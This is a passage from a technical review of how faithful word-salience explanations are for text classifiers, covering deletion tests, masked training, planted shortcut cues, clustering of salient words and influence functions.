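| Full film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Film-review sentences | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes notes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |

On sentence pairs, Integrated Gradients was the best method for RoBERTa but worse than random for the BiLSTM. Attention did very well on the diabetes notes, where Jain and Wallace had found it hard to change the attention weights without changing the output. Some of the figures for those notes are uncertain by 15 points or more, but the general result is clear enough. No method was best in every case, and Madsen and colleagues advise researchers to test the methods on their own task and model.

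Retraining has a major drawback, though. It tests how well a method works for a type of model on a dataset, and it uses the classifier that produced the published list only in the first round. Masking can also leak the correct label. If "bad" is masked only in negative reviews, any "bad" that remains indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can only make a method look less faithful than it is.

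A third problem, which bears directly on word lists, is that the retrained classifier does badly if the masked words carried information about the label, whether or not the original classifier used them. A word-count baseline could therefore pass this test even though it uses no information about the original classifier.

#### Training with masked texts

The alternative is to train the classifier on texts with missing tokens as well as whole ones. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every text to each training batch, with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens left, chosen at random. Accuracy on whole texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points.

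Deletion scores also changed a lot. On yes/no questions about a passage, the comprehensiveness of LIME's top words was 0.52 for ordinary classifiers and 0.36 for those trained with masked texts. Hase and colleagues think ordinary classifiers often score better because texts unlike a model's training data can more easily push its confidence to 0 or 1.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) took this further in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* by leaving half of the texts in each training batch whole and masking anywhere from none to all of the tokens in the other half. To check whether this worked, they compare the model's internal vectors for a masked test text with those for randomly masked validation texts. A low p-value indicates that the text is unfamiliar to the model. A high p-value doesn't prove that the text is familiar, but earlier studies hadn't checked at all.

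In a comparison of nine scoring methods on 16 datasets, methods that compute their scores by masking tokens were generally more faithful than gradient scores. This makes sense because masking methods also depend on how the model handles masked texts, and here the model had learned to handle them sensibly.

Training with masked texts takes little extra compute, and the model being tested is the same one that people will use. But the method requires developers to change how they train, so it doesn't help with a word list from a classifier that was already trained without masked texts.

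#### Natural replacements

A researcher can also replace each deleted word with a plausible one. Hase and colleagues tried input marginalisation, which averages the classifier's output over replacements that BERT suggests. Accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best way of removing tokens. A likely reason is that a fluent replacement can add new evidence, as "great" does in "The film was ___".

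Sentences written by hand avoid this. Mor and colleagues added "It is just a small item" to toy reviews, which left no holes in the texts, and they put the control word "usual" in the same place as "small". But writing such sentences for a whole list is slow.

### A word list from a kitchen scene

*Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) applied deletion and insertion tests to a model that uses transcripts of speech to screen for dementia. In the 48 test transcripts, people describe a drawing called Cookie Theft, in which a child on a stool reaches for cookies while a woman washes dishes. Half of the speakers had dementia. The training data were 105 transcripts of conversations about health and 108 other descriptions of the drawing.

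The main model adds a prompt to each transcript, a sentence that begins "Patient has diagnosis" and ends with a hidden word for BERT to guess. Guesses such as "dementia" and "disordered" count as dementia, and "healthy" counts as healthy. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde compared this prompt-based model with two ordinary BERT classifiers, one of which also had the prompt in its input, and trained each model five times from different random seeds. The prompt-based model was right on 82.9% of the transcripts on average and the other two on 80.8%, a difference of one transcript in 48.

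To make the word list, they scored every token with Integrated Gradients and averaged each word's signed scores over its occurrences and the five runs. They kept the 163 words that occurred at least 10 times and in an average of at least five transcripts. The count of 10 is a total across all five runs, so a word can reach it with fewer than 10 occurrences in the transcripts. "Something", the third word on the list, occurs only five times.

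The words that pointed most strongly towards dementia were "reach", "out", "something", "anything" and "cookies". Those that pointed most strongly away from it were "okay", "lid", "guess", "cabinets" and "curtains". Many of these words name things in the picture. They could be useful if people with dementia notice different things in it, but the list doesn't show that they do. The scores were also unstable across the five runs. "Cookies" averaged 0.113, with a standard deviation of 0.191.

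Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde then scored one of the five trained models with SHAP. Of the 20 words at the two ends of the Integrated Gradients list, 11 pointed in the same direction under both methods, and chance alone would give about 10. "Cookies" pointed towards dementia under Integrated Gradients and away from it under SHAP. Under SHAP, "reach" pointed towards dementia and "reaching" away from it. Some of the disagreement between the methods may come from comparing SHAP scores for one model with Integrated Gradients scores averaged over five.

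The deletion and insertion tests used the tokens in each transcript that pointed most strongly towards dementia. The table shows how much masking these tokens lowered the predicted probability of dementia and how much restoring them raised it. Both numbers should be positive if the scores are faithful.

| Model | Test | Top 5% | Top 20% | Top 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt-based | Deletion | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.032 |
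| Prompt-based | Insertion | −0.019 | −0.035 | −0.092 |
| Ordinary | Deletion | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Ordinary | Insertion | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.122 |
| Ordinary, with added sentence | Deletion | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Ordinary, with added sentence | Insertion | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.123 |

Restoring the supposed evidence for dementia made the prompt-based model less likely to predict dementia. The ordinary classifiers changed in the expected direction, even the one given the same added sentence, so the wording of that sentence can't be the reason. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suspect that the cause is the step in which the model answers by predicting a hidden word. That step may combine information from the whole transcript in a way that single-word scores can't express. The model had clearly learned something about the diagnosis, because a logistic regression could recover the diagnosis from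 the model's internal vector for the hidden word with an F1 of 0.80, slightly better than from the ordinary classifiers' vectors.

The insertion results are hard to interpret because they don't match the paper's definitions. The paper defines deletion as comparing the original transcript with one in which the top tokens are masked, and insertion as starting from that masked transcript and restoring the same tokens. Under these definitions, the two tests should give identical numbers. They don't, so the insertion test must have started from some other text, perhaps one with many more tokens masked. If so, the objection about strange texts applies even more strongly to the insertion test.

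The study also has no control with random tokens. Restoring any half of a transcript might raise the ordinary classifier's probability by 0.12. In another test, masking the half of the tokens with the largest scores in either direction raised that classifier's probability of dementia by 0.33. Those tokens may have been evidence of health, as Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suggest, or the classifier may give a higher probability of dementia to any transcript full of masks.

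The comparison between the three models is more convincing than any single number because the test was the same for all of them, and it gives good reason to distrust the prompt-based model's word scores. But like Tan and Kok's test, this one removed each text's own top tokens instead of the words on the pooled list. Testing the list would mean removing "reach" from the eight transcripts that contain it, and doing the same for every other listed word.

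### When fewer words make a model surer

Delaunay's November 2026 audit does include random controls. It covers "System 1" decision models, a type of classifier that companies began releasing in September 2026. The user supplies a text, a question and a fixed set of answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. The main deletion results are for Tev1-0.8B, the smallest of the five models audited, on 100 inputs.

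Some of the inputs were pairs of sentences, and the model had to judge whether one follows from the other. Others were computer-generated notes on emergency patients, and the model had to judge whether the patient needs immediate care. Each note has one or two sentences with clinical evidence, such as dangerously low blood pressure, and some neutral sentences. A third of the notes also contain an alarming but medically irrelevant sentence, for example that the family is very worried. The table gives average scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

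| Ranking | Sentence pairs, comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs, sufficiency | Notes, comprehensiveness | Notes, sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.591 | 0.277 | 0.382 | 0.013 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.289 | 0.455 | −0.096 |
| SHAP | 0.658 | 0.260 | 0.422 | −0.108 |
| SHAP on log-odds | 0.664 | 0.287 | 0.445 | −0.124 |
| Random order | 0.195 | 0.528 | 0.052 | 0.366 |

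Every method beat the random order by a wide margin, so the scores did identify words that mattered to this model. The margin on sentence pairs shrank when Delaunay replaced words with a mask string instead of deleting them, with comprehensiveness falling from 0.664 to 0.598 for the best method and rising from 0.195 to 0.297 for random words.

On the notes, sufficiency was negative for LIME and both versions of SHAP. The model was more confident in its decision with only the top words left than with the full note, by an average of up to 0.124. Delaunay attributes this to the neutral and alarming sentences diluting the evidence. If so, a list of top words would make the evidence for the decision look stronger than it was, because it leaves out the text that lowered the model's confidence.

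The strangeness of the shortened notes could also be the cause, and results from Hase and colleagues suggest that both explanations can be right. They searched for small sets of words that kept the model's confidence high. On sentence pairs, the best sets from a random search had a sufficiency of −0.02 for ordinary classifiers and 0.15 for those trained with masked texts, so this training removed the extra confidence. On questions about longer passages, sufficiency hardly changed, from −0.07 to −0.06.

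Deletion scores can also miss real effects when a model is very sure. Delaunay gives the example of a note with two warning signs, either of which would be enough. Removing one lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the same change is from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence. One version of SHAP explains log-odds for this reason. Across four models, it beat ordinary SHAP when Delaunay measured the drops in log-odds, and the two were about equal when he measured them in probabilities.

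Because a program wrote the notes, Delaunay also knew which sentences contained the clinical evidence. For notes that the model classified correctly, 55% to 56% of the words ranked highest by removing one word at a time were in those sentences, compared with 48% to 49% for the two versions of SHAP and about 33% for a random order. Yet removing one word at a time had the lowest comprehensiveness of the four methods, so a method can score best on deletion without being the best at finding the evidence a doctor would want. The model may have used words outside the clinical sentences, in which case the deletion test is the better guide to what it did.

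### Explanations chosen by the test that grades them

When deletion scores are the standard measure of faithfulness, researchers can design methods to do well on them. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) presents a method for scoring words in transformer classifiers. It takes the internal vectors of a text's tokens, subtracts those of a reference text that the classifier is sure doesn't belong to the class, and multiplies the difference by gradients and attention weights. The subtraction is meant to remove what the two texts share. Using 30 reference texts gives 30 sets of word scores for the same text.

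The method then runs a deletion test on each set. It discards every set whose average drop is less than one standard deviation above the mean, and averages the rest. Han and colleagues evaluated the result with another deletion test, using BERT on four collections of reviews. Contrast-CAT's AOPC averaged 0.696, compared with 0.534 for the best earlier method in their comparison. Without the selection step, Contrast-CAT averaged 0.556. Most of its lead therefore came from the selection step, which uses the same kind of test as the evaluation.

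This is legitimate if the aim is to find words whose removal changes the output. But a high score then doesn't provide independent evidence that the method's other steps work, and the selection will also favour words whose removal changes the output only because it makes the text strange. Hase and colleagues used selection alone, drawing random sets of words, testing each set on the model and keeping the best. Given the same amount of computing, this beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons.

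Han and colleagues also checked whether each method ranks words differently for different classes. Raw attention gave the same ranking for every class, with a rank correlation of 1.00 between classes on all four collections. Attention lists for positive and negative reviews can therefore differ only because they come from different texts.

One of the weakest methods in Han and colleagues' comparison multiplies attention weights by their gradients. Its average AOPC was only 0.071 when they removed the highest-ranked tokens first, but 0.689 when they removed the lowest-ranked tokens first. The method had ranked the important tokens last, possibly because of a reversed sign. With its order reversed, the ranking would have nearly matched Contrast-CAT, without reference texts or a selection step. Their tables have no row for a random order, which would have made the problem easy to notice because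 this ranking scored far worse than chance.

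## Can a word list reveal a shortcut that the model has learned?

Finding shortcuts is probably the most useful thing a developer can do with a word list. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about, such as the message headers in the posts about atheism. Testing whether word lists reveal shortcuts is hard because nobody knows all the shortcuts an ordinary classifier has learned. Researchers therefore plant one, confirm that the classifier uses it, and check whether it gets the highest salience scores.

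### Made-up tokens that give away the label

Bastings and colleagues ran this test on film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments, some of them toxic. They copied some of the texts, inserted made-up tokens at random places, and labeled each copy according to its tokens, regardless of the rest of the text. Adding these copies made each training set 20% larger. They used the tokens A, B and C to make three kinds of cue, as follows.

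| Cue | What decides the label |
| --- | --- |
| Single token | A means class 0 and B means class 1 |
| Token in context | A means class 0 and B means class 1, but only if C is also in the text |
| Ordered pair | The text contains both A and B, and whichever comes first decides |

For the last two cues, they also inserted single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so a token alone did not predict the label.

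BERT and BiLSTM classifiers trained on this mixture got at least 99.7% of the planted test texts right. The same networks trained without planted texts got 50% right, no better than guessing, so nothing else in those texts helped them predict the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points, so a developer who looked only at that accuracy would not have noticed the shortcut.

Two measures show how well a method finds the planted tokens. For a cue of k tokens, precision is the share of those tokens that the method ranks in the top k. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one must go to find them all. If a method ranks one of two planted tokens first and the other 40th, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 40.

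The table gives precision averaged over the three datasets. Integrated Gradients used logits, with the mask token as the reference for BERT and zeros for the BiLSTM. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | BiLSTM, single | BiLSTM, context | BiLSTM, ordered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
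| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The gradient norm was almost perfect on BERT, but on the BiLSTM it usually found only one token of a two-token cue. Gradient times input did badly on BERT but much better on the BiLSTM. A method that passes this test on one type of network may therefore fail on another. Each figure comes from a single training run per dataset and cue, so small differences in the table mean little.

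A method that finds a simple cue won't necessarily find a harder one either. On full film reviews, gradient times input found every single-token cue in the BiLSTM, but its precision on the context cue was only 0.35. Its mean rank for that cue was 212, worse than the 161 for a random order. It must often have ranked one of the cue's two tokens near the bottom, which happens with a signed score if the token gets a negative score as evidence against the prediction.

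LIME's results depended on its settings. Its precision on single tokens in the Wikipedia comments fell from 0.98 to 0.67 for BERT when it used 100 altered copies of each text instead of 1,000. It also generally did better when it replaced words with BERT's unknown-word token rather than the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because BERT's training on the task included the unknown-word token but not the mask token.

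Even with perfect salience scores, a word list would explain the ordered-pair shortcut poorly. Both tokens occur in both classes, so they would be at the top of both lists. A reader would learn that the tokens matter, but not that their order decides the label.

The good results for the gradient norm seem to conflict with those of Zafar and colleagues, who found that it picked much the same words from a trained BERT as from a partly untrained one. Both can be true, because a token that decides the label by itself has a very large effect on the output, while in an ordinary text many words have small effects and the encoder may determine how they rank. But the planted tokens are also unlike any real word, and the gradient norm might rank such tokens high in any model. The classifiers trained without planted texts would be a good control for this, but Bastings and colleagues report their accuracy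 and not which tokens ranked highest.

### A shortcut made of "a" and "the"

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested attention, which that comparison left out, using a cue made of ordinary words. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in those labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Because the labels were random, a classifier that ignored the articles would be right only about half the time. Their BiLSTM was right over 97% of the time, so it must have relied on the articles almost entirely.

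Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention; their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%. A list that ranked words by average attention would hardly have distinguished the articles, the only words that mattered, from the rest. The likely reason is context mixing, since the BiLSTM can carry the information that a review uses *the* to every later position.

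In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were randomly set to all "a" or all "the". When the second half was informative, its articles received 12.0% of the attention on average, and the uninformative articles received about the same. When the first half was informative, its articles averaged 15.9% and the uninformative ones 5.9%, but the 15.9% figure had a standard deviation of 25.7 points across training runs. In one run, the attention fell almost entirely on the informative articles, so attention would have seemed to work very well if the network had been trained only that time.

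Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, in which one part picks some of the words and a second part classifies the text from those words alone. The picked words must therefore contain the cue. With a quota of 7% to 15% of the words, two such models picked nearly as many articles as possible, except that one of them tended to pick the first few words of each review at the lowest quota. In the harder version, however, the models also picked uninformative articles. The second part can ignore words it receives, so a picked word is not necessarily one that the model used.

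Many published lists would also have omitted this shortcut, whatever the scores were, because they exclude stop words such as "a" and "the".

### Rare cues in language models

Real shortcuts are seldom as frequent or as reliable as these. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted rarer ones. They put one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. The names were in only 72 of nearly 25,000 training reviews. The table shows the model's accuracy on test reviews, grouped by which actor's name they contained.

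| True class | Original actor | Actor from positive reviews | Actor from negative reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

When a name appeared in about 0.3% of the training reviews, the model misclassified about two thirds of the negative reviews that contained it. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that named an actor associated with the opposite class. Even when a name appeared in just 0.1% of the training reviews, and only 80% of those were in the matching class, accuracy on reviews with the wrong actor fell by 4 points.

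A pooled list can easily miss a rare cue. Suppose an actor's name appears in 0.3% of reviews and scores 0.9 wherever it occurs, while "film" appears in 20% and scores 0.05. Averaged over all reviews, the name gets 0.0027 and "film" gets 0.01, so "film" ranks higher. Averaging over each word's occurrences instead would put the name far ahead, but it would also fill the list with words that occur only once.

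Eshuijs and colleagues also looked inside the model by running a review with the planted name, swapping in internal vectors from the same review with a random name, and recording which swaps changed the output. They found that a few attention heads in the last layers were responsible for the name's effect. These heads put more weight on the planted name than on a random one and pushed the output towards the class associated with it before the model had processed the whole review. A scoring method that traces these heads' output back to the words found the names effectively, and switching the heads off greatly reduced the names' influence with little effect on other reviews. Attention was informative here because the researchers had first shown which heads affected the label.

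*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes a search for shortcuts in large reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The search looks for words in a prompt that trigger a refusal. It masks one token of the prompt at a time and measures how much the probabilities of the refusal's tokens change, while keeping the written reasoning fixed. This isolates a word's direct effect on the answer. But a word can also cause a refusal indirectly, by leading the model to write "this request is dangerous" in its reasoning. Masking that word will change little because the sentence is still there, so the word could get a low score.

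Some researchers simply define the top-scoring words as shortcuts. *DBR* (2025), a method for making classifiers less dependent on shortcuts, selects the tokens with the highest Integrated Gradients scores in each text and labels them shortcut tokens. By that definition, "delicious" is a shortcut in a restaurant review, even though a good classifier should use it.

### Grouping the texts first

Ebert and colleagues sort texts into groups by their salient words and make a separate list for each group, which keeps a small set of odd texts from being overlooked in a pooled list. They represent each text as a vector of the scores of its top five tokens, then use a standard clustering program to group texts with similar vectors.

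They first tried this on film-review sentences with a planted context cue like the one above, using the gradient norm and a BERT classifier. Among the sentences the classifier put in one class, 227 contained the cue. When the program made three groups, one consisted of exactly those 227 sentences.

They then took 2,500 real film reviews that BERT had classified as negative and made five groups.

| Share of reviews | Top words |
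| --- | --- |
| 71% | terrible, horrible, boring, recommend, dull |
| 8% | worst, terrible, avoid, bad, horrible |
| 8% | bad, horrible, acting, worst, recommend |
| 6% | awful, worst, avoid, bad, terrible |
| 5% | 10, 4, 3, /, 2 |

The last group consists of reviews that state a rating, such as "3 out of 10", so the classifier can predict the label from the rating alone. A single list for all 2,500 reviews would probably have looked like the first row. A developer can't understand the shortcut from the numbers alone, because "3" means little without "out of 10", but can use them to choose which reviews to read.

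A search for rating phrases found 245 of them among the 2,500 reviews. In the last group, 98% of the reviews had a rating, and the group contained half of all reviews with one. Most of the other reviews with a rating had at most one digit among their five top tokens. When Ebert and colleagues grouped the reviews by their word-count baseline, PMI, the best group had a precision of 0.12 and a recall of 0.19. That precision is hardly better than chance, since about 10% of all reviews had a rating. PMI misses the ratings because "3" also occurs in positive reviews. Integrated Gradients did no better than PMI, with a precision of 0.13 and a recall of 0.16, so finding the ratings depended on the choice of score.

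The ratings were a known shortcut before the grouping method was used to find them. Two teams had found them by studying these reviews by hand, and one of the teams, Ross, Marasović and Peters, had shown that BERT-like models rely on them. A plot of the Wikipedia comments showed a less expected pattern, a dense cluster of harmless comments that began with "redirect talk:", a prefix that software adds automatically. Such comments make up more than 1% of the test set, and a classifier can learn nothing about toxicity from them. PMI did not link "redirect" or "talk" to the harmless class. Ebert and colleagues infer from the scores that the classifier treats the prefix as strong evidence that a comment is harmless, but they did not test this by adding the prefix to toxic comments.

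The method was less helpful for explaining individual mistakes. Of 200 misclassified comments, 28 were puzzling, and for each of these the researchers looked up training comments with similar salient words. This suggested an explanation for 22 of the 28, compared with 20 when they looked up comments by PMI.

### Word clouds that people used to repair a classifier

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) tested word clouds by having people act on them. The classifiers were small convolutional networks with 30 filters, each responding to certain phrases of two to four words. Each filter's cloud showed the phrases that activated it most. Ten crowdworkers looked at each cloud and chose the class it fitted, if any. If the majority's choice differed from the class that the filter supported in the network, the researchers switched the filter off and retrained the last layer.

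These clouds avoid several problems with pooled lists. They show phrases instead of single words, and each describes one part of the network instead of a whole class. They are also faithful almost by construction, because a filter's output for a text is its response to the phrase that activates it most.

A first experiment found that crowdworkers could tell the useful filters from the others. The networks had learned to classify restaurant reviews from only 500 examples, so some filters were bad. The researchers ranked the filters by how well the crowdworkers' answers matched the network's use of them. Switching off the ten best lowered the F1 score from 0.732 to 0.676, while switching off the ten worst raised it to 0.743. With product categories, switching off the ten best lowered F1 from 0.829 to 0.744, while switching off the ten worst lowered it only to 0.821.

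The clearest success was with posts about atheism and Christianity, even though the researchers had removed the message headers and footers this time. Many of the prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as "Keith" and "Schneider". The researchers removed about 14 of the 30 filters based on the crowdworkers' answers. F1 on similar posts fell from 0.853 to 0.828, but on web pages about the two subjects it rose from 0.731 to 0.799. One would expect this if the removed filters had been detecting features of the newsgroup. The comparison would be stronger with a third set of networks with 14 random filters removed, because removing any filters might help on unfamiliar texts.

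The second experiment was about gender bias. It used two tasks, telling surgeons' biographies from nurses' and detecting abusive tweets. Each gap in the table is the amount by which the error rate for texts about men differs from the overall rate, plus the corresponding amount for texts about women. A gap of zero means the error rates are the same.

| Task | Who chose the filters to remove | Gap in false positives | Gap in false negatives | F1 |
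| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgeon or nurse | Nobody | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Crowdworkers | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Surgeon or nurse | One annotator | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive tweets | Nobody | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive tweets | Crowdworkers | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abusive tweets | One annotator | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

On the tweets, the crowdworkers' choices made the bias worse. Many filters responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the crowdworkers, who were asked about relevance, kept these filters because the phrases were abusive. The annotator was instead told to remove every filter whose main phrases mentioned gender. This reduced both gaps in both tasks, but it works only if somebody already suspects gender bias.

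The approach also did poorly with a BiLSTM, where removing the ten filters in the middle of the ranking did more damage than removing the ten best. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues think their clouds didn't describe the BiLSTM's features accurately. The standard version of BERT has 768 features before its last layer, too many for people to judge one by one.

Researchers now make similar word lists for features that sparse autoencoders extract from language models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses such lists to test whether a feature that is active in texts containing reasoning detects reasoning or only words like "therefore". The test takes the words that activate the feature most, inserts a few of them into texts without reasoning, and measures how much the feature's activity rises. If the rise is at least 0.8 standard deviations and is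 statistically significant, the paper classifies the feature as driven by words. The same test would also work for a classifier's word list, since it shows whether the listed words are enough to produce the effect outside their usual context.

### Shortcuts that are not words

Some shortcuts don't depend on particular words, so a word list can't show them. Suppose a classifier flags every message of more than 200 words as a complaint. Deleting any one word from a 250-word message doesn't change the prediction. If SHAP deletes words, it gives each word an equal score of 1/250, and adding up these scores over many messages produces a list of the most frequent words. If SHAP masks words instead, the length stays the same and every score is zero. Grouping the texts doesn't help either, because the method of Ebert and colleagues cannot detect shortcuts based on length or a word's position.

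A classifier can also use a missing word as a cue. In the beer reviews, it could recognise positive reviews by the absence of "a". Since "a" isn't in those reviews, it has no score there, even though its absence explains the decision.

Classifiers that judge whether one sentence implies another tend to decide that it does if the two share many words. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) looked for this known shortcut in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* by tracing decisions back to training examples instead of words. They used influence functions, a statistical technique that Koh and Liang (2017) had adapted to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. An influence function estimates how the model's confidence in a prediction would change if a given training example had been left out.

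A test on BERT supported the estimates reasonably well. When Han and colleagues removed the 10% of training examples that most supported a prediction and retrained the model, its confidence in that prediction fell by an average of 6.0% on film-review sentences and 11.6% on sentence pairs. Removing a random 10% lowered confidence by 1.7% on the reviews and hardly changed it on the pairs.

On film reviews, the method agreed with word scores. Training sentences tended to be influential if they contained a high-scoring word from the test sentence and had the same label. On sentence pairs the opposite was true, which suggests that single words explain little there. For example, the model correctly predicted that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager". The most influential training examples were about unrelated subjects, but in all of them the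 two sentences shared many words, and some had the phrases in reverse order. A developer who read them could guess that the model was counting shared words instead of using the grammar of the passive.

To measure this, Han and colleagues fitted a curve to the training examples for each test pair:

overlap = a × influence² + b × influence + c

Overlap is the share of words that the two sentences in a pair have in common. A large positive overlap coefficient means that the examples with the most influence, for or against the prediction, have unusually high overlap. The coefficient averaged 0.0033 on 30 pairs designed to mislead models that count shared words, five times its average on 50 ordinary pairs. It was practically the same whether or not the model was misled. When the researchers added "not" to the second sentence, the overlap coefficient fell sharply and the negation coefficient went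 from negative to positive, as expected if the model was now responding to "not".

This evidence is still indirect, because, as Han and colleagues point out, finding a cue in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to conclude that the model used it. The method is also slow, taking about ten minutes per test text with 10,000 training examples on the hardware of the time. And researchers can fit the curve only for a cue that somebody has already thought of.

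### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In most planted-cue tests, the researchers know which tokens to look for, but a developer with a new classifier doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this difference with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital's tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class, and confirmed that the networks relied on the planted cue.

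Heatmaps from the faulty networks highlighted the tag when the image contained it. For X-rays of hands, the heatmaps made from plain gradients had an average similarity of 0.65 to an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. But the similarity was still 0.56 for sound networks, which ignored the tag, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily have rejected a sound network. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the methods.

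They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network that identified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some were told about possible shortcuts. The median rating for the faulty network was 4 without explanations and 3 with heatmaps, so the heatmaps made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject it. Knowing about possible shortcuts didn't change either rating. The median fell below 3 only in the group that had been told what to look for and saw how much chosen concepts, including the shortcut, mattered to the network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to this work, however, argues that some explanations may reveal unsuspected shortcuts.

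Word lists may be somewhat better than heatmaps at revealing shortcuts. An odd name or a number among words of praise is easier to notice than a slight blur. A list also covers texts that the developer would never have opened. If a shortcut occurs in 0.3% of texts, as the actors' names did, somebody who inspects 50 random texts has only a 14% chance of seeing it, while a list made from the whole collection includes every occurrence. But word lists would also raise false alarms, because a rare name can score high in a classifier that hardly uses it. It is therefore still worth swapping in other names before concluding that the classifier relies on them.
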